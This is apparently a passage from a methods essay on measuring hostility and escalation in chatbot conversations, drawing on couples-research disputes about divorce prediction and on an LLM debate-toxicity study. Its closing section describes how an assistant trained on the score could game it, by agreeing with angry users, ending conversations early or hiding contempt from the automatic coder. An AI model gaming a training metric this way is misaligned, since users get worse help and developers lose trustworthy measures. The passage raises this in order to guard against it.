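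Pairing each conversation that goes wrong with one that doesn't makes forecasts look more useful than they are, because half the conversations in the test go wrong. A forecast that catches 80% of the bad conversations and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones would be 80% accurate in such a test. If only 10 conversations in 1,000 go wrong in practice, it would flag 8 of them along with 198 good ones, so about 4% of its warnings would be right. Researchers should report the percentage of warnings that would be right at the rate conversations go wrong in practice.

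### Longer debates as a possible outcome

Conversation length can also be an outcome if the parties are trying to reach agreement. In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) had copies of a language model debate each other on controversial subjects. They varied how toxic the debaters' instructions were and counted the arguments exchanged before each debate ended.

| Toxicity | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-OSS 120B | Mistral Small 24B |
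| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.5 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Mild | 11.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Moderate | 11.8 | 12.5 | 13.1 |
| Heavy | Too few debates | 13.4 | 20.1 |

Toxicity lengthened the debates for all three models. Moderate toxicity added about 25% for Llama, 63% for GPT-OSS and 58% for the much smaller Mistral. Heavy toxicity added 74% for GPT-OSS and 143% for Mistral, but there is no figure for Llama because it refused to produce enough heavily toxic debates. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest that larger models may be less affected, but they compare Llama's moderate increase with the heavy increases of the other two. The three models also come from different developers, so size is only one of many differences between them.

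The experiment shows that toxic instructions cause longer debates, but not that reciprocity does. A model told to be toxic may also concede less readily, which would prolong the debate even if its opponent stayed polite. Researchers could use the variation within each condition to test a sequence measure. For example, Mistral's heavily toxic debates averaged 20 arguments, with a standard deviation of about 16. A researcher could code the first six turns of each debate and test whether reciprocity in those turns predicts the debate's length, after controlling for how toxic they were.

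A short debate isn't necessarily a good one. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold report that the toxic debater won significantly more often than its opponent, so some debates may have ended because one side gave in to abuse.

### The dispute over predicting divorce

Couples researchers have argued for decades over whether turn-by-turn measures predict anything. In 1992 Gottman and the psychologist Robert Levenson reported on couples they had followed for four years. They kept a running total of each partner's positive minus negative remarks during an argument and called a couple "regulated" if both totals climbed. The other couples' marriages were at greater risk of breaking up. The running totals don't show who was answering whom.

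According to the Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ*, another study from 1992 predicted with 93.6% accuracy which couples would divorce. The journalist Laurie Abraham objected that such results weren't really forecasts. In a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Shooting down b.s. claims about divorce predictions*, she describes a 1998 study of 57 newlywed couples. Gottman already knew which couples had divorced when a computer built the equation that best separated the divorced, happy and unhappy ones, and he didn't test that equation on new couples.

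An equation built this way will fit partly by luck, just as a study that tests many lags will produce some false alarms. The remedy is *cross-validation*, testing the finished equation on cases not used to build it. Heyman and Slep criticized divorce prediction studies for skipping this step in *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation* (2001).

High accuracy also means little when divorce is uncommon. Abraham imagined 1,000 couples, of whom 160 divorce, and an equation that is wrong about 20% of those who divorce and 20% of those who don't. It would predict divorce for 296 couples, but only 128 of them (43%) would divorce. The Gottman Institute illustrates its newlywed research with 130 couples who stayed married and 17 who divorced, and calculates that 90% accuracy would be practically impossible by blind guessing. But predicting that nobody will divorce would be right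 for 130 of the 147 couples (88%) and would identify none of those at risk.

The institute replies that six of Gottman's seven studies did make predictions, because each began with a hypothesis about what leads to divorce and then followed the couples. It adds that other groups, including Rand Conger's at Iowa State University, have replicated some of the results. *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* accepts that few studies have been cross-validated but argues that enough agree to give confidence in some of the major patterns.

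The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a prediction. Choosing the factors in advance guards against luck, but the weights and cut-offs can still fit one group of couples too closely. Repeated findings that contempt is associated with divorce support the claim that contempt matters, but they don't show how accurate any particular equation would be for new couples. The institute's example of testing rival theories is Gottman and Levenson's *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002). The paper calls its model "post hoc" and uses only the 21 of 79 couples who divorced, so it concerns when those marriages ended and can't identify which couples will divorce.

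A chatbot researcher can easily avoid most of this dispute. Logs contain thousands of conversations, so the researcher can set some aside and publish the exact formula, with its weights and cut-offs, before looking at those conversations.

### When conflict goes with improvement

A measure may also predict the opposite of what its designer expects. Gottman and Krokoff found that husbands who disagreed and criticised more were less satisfied at the time (a correlation of −0.67), but their satisfaction tended to improve over the next three years (0.50). Wives showed a similar pattern. But husbands who withdrew more tended to become less satisfied. They suggested that open conflict might help in the long run if it didn't lead to defensiveness, stubbornness or withdrawal.

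*Does marital agony precede marital ecstasy?*, a reply published soon afterwards, argued that the result was probably a statistical artefact. Gottman and Krokoff had picked the most and least satisfied couples from a larger group and correlated conflict with the raw change in their satisfaction. Couples studied in a bad month will argue more and report less satisfaction, then recover, so conflict will seem to predict improvement, especially when the couples are chosen from the extremes.

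Gottman and Krokoff had partly anticipated the problem. They compared the raw changes in satisfaction with changes adjusted for starting satisfaction, and the two correlated at 0.97 in the sample behind the main result. This implies that starting satisfaction explained only about 6% of the variation in change. In a second sample, which they added to study specific emotions, the correlation was 0.68, which implies about 54%. The artefact is therefore a less convincing explanation for the main result than for their finding that wives' contempt went with later improvement. But the main result still rests on 23 couples and a table of 120 correlations, about six of which would pass the usual threshold by chance, so it needed testing on a fresh sample as much as the divorce equations did.

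A chatbot user who complains may get a better answer, while one who says nothing may give up. If a measure counts complaints as hostility, high scores could therefore be associated with later success. Researchers should test complaints and insults separately before treating either as a warning sign.

More recent work tests whether couples do worse after periods when they are more negative than usual. *Within-Couple Associations Between Communication and Relationship Satisfaction Over Time* (Johnson, Lavner and colleagues, 2021) studied 316 American, 365 Swiss and 3,405 German couples, each up to five times. Couples were more satisfied than usual when they were less negative than usual. Effects on later satisfaction were less consistent. In the Swiss study, the only one that filmed and coded arguments, observed negativity in one year didn't significantly predict either partner's satisfaction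 the next year.

Johnson and colleagues also note that pooled results from many studies link negativity with lower satisfaction later. Both findings can be true, because negative couples may fare worse than positive ones even if one unusually bad year does little lasting harm. Measurements a year apart could also miss an effect that lasts a week. If a chatbot log identifies users, a researcher can compare each user's worse conversations with their better ones and check what happens within days.

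The choice of outcome can change which measure looks best. *Predicting marital distress and dissolution* (2006) followed 85 German couples from before marriage to five years later. Hostility and neuroticism distinguished couples who separated or divorced from those who stayed married. Among those who stayed married, communication distinguished satisfied couples from dissatisfied ones. Similarly, chatbot users' general temper might predict which of them leave, while reciprocity might predict which of them stay but complain. Researchers should therefore name the main outcome in advance rather than test several and report whichever one worked.

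### Other models, languages and versions

A measure validated on one chatbot may fail on another that expresses negativity differently. A coding scheme built around sarcasm would miss an assistant that reacts by abruptly quitting the conversation. The known cases and the reruns take little enough work to repeat for each new model or version, with coders who don't know which is which. If the measure predicts less accurately after an update, the researcher needs to know whether the assistant has changed or the coders have stopped recognising its hostility.

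Johnson and colleagues faced a similar problem with questionnaires, and checked that the questions worked the same way for both partners and at each point in time. A chatbot researcher can give coders the same conversation in two languages and compare the codes. Native speakers should also write some of the known cases from scratch rather than leaving them all to translation, because a blunt request may be normal in one language and insulting in another, and the models in Habib and colleagues' study judged Bangla insults badly.

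### What happens if a model trains on the score

Once developers use the measure as a training target, an assistant may improve its score without treating users better. In set A from the earlier example, the assistant was negative after 20% of hostile turns and 5% of others. If training made it negative after 20% of all turns, the difference would be zero and the reciprocity score perfect, although its share of negative turns would have tripled. Rewarding a low base rate as well would prevent this, but the assistant could still improve its score by agreeing with whatever an angry user says, ending conversations before a second insult, or expressing contempt in wording that the automatic coder misses.

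Developers who train on the escalation score need tests that are not used in training, such as new scripts, a coder from a different model family, blinded readers and a count of completed tasks. A training score that keeps improving while readers see no less hostility or users solve fewer of their problems would be a warning sign. These tests also lose their value if developers keep choosing the version that scores best on them, so some should stay unused until the final release decision.
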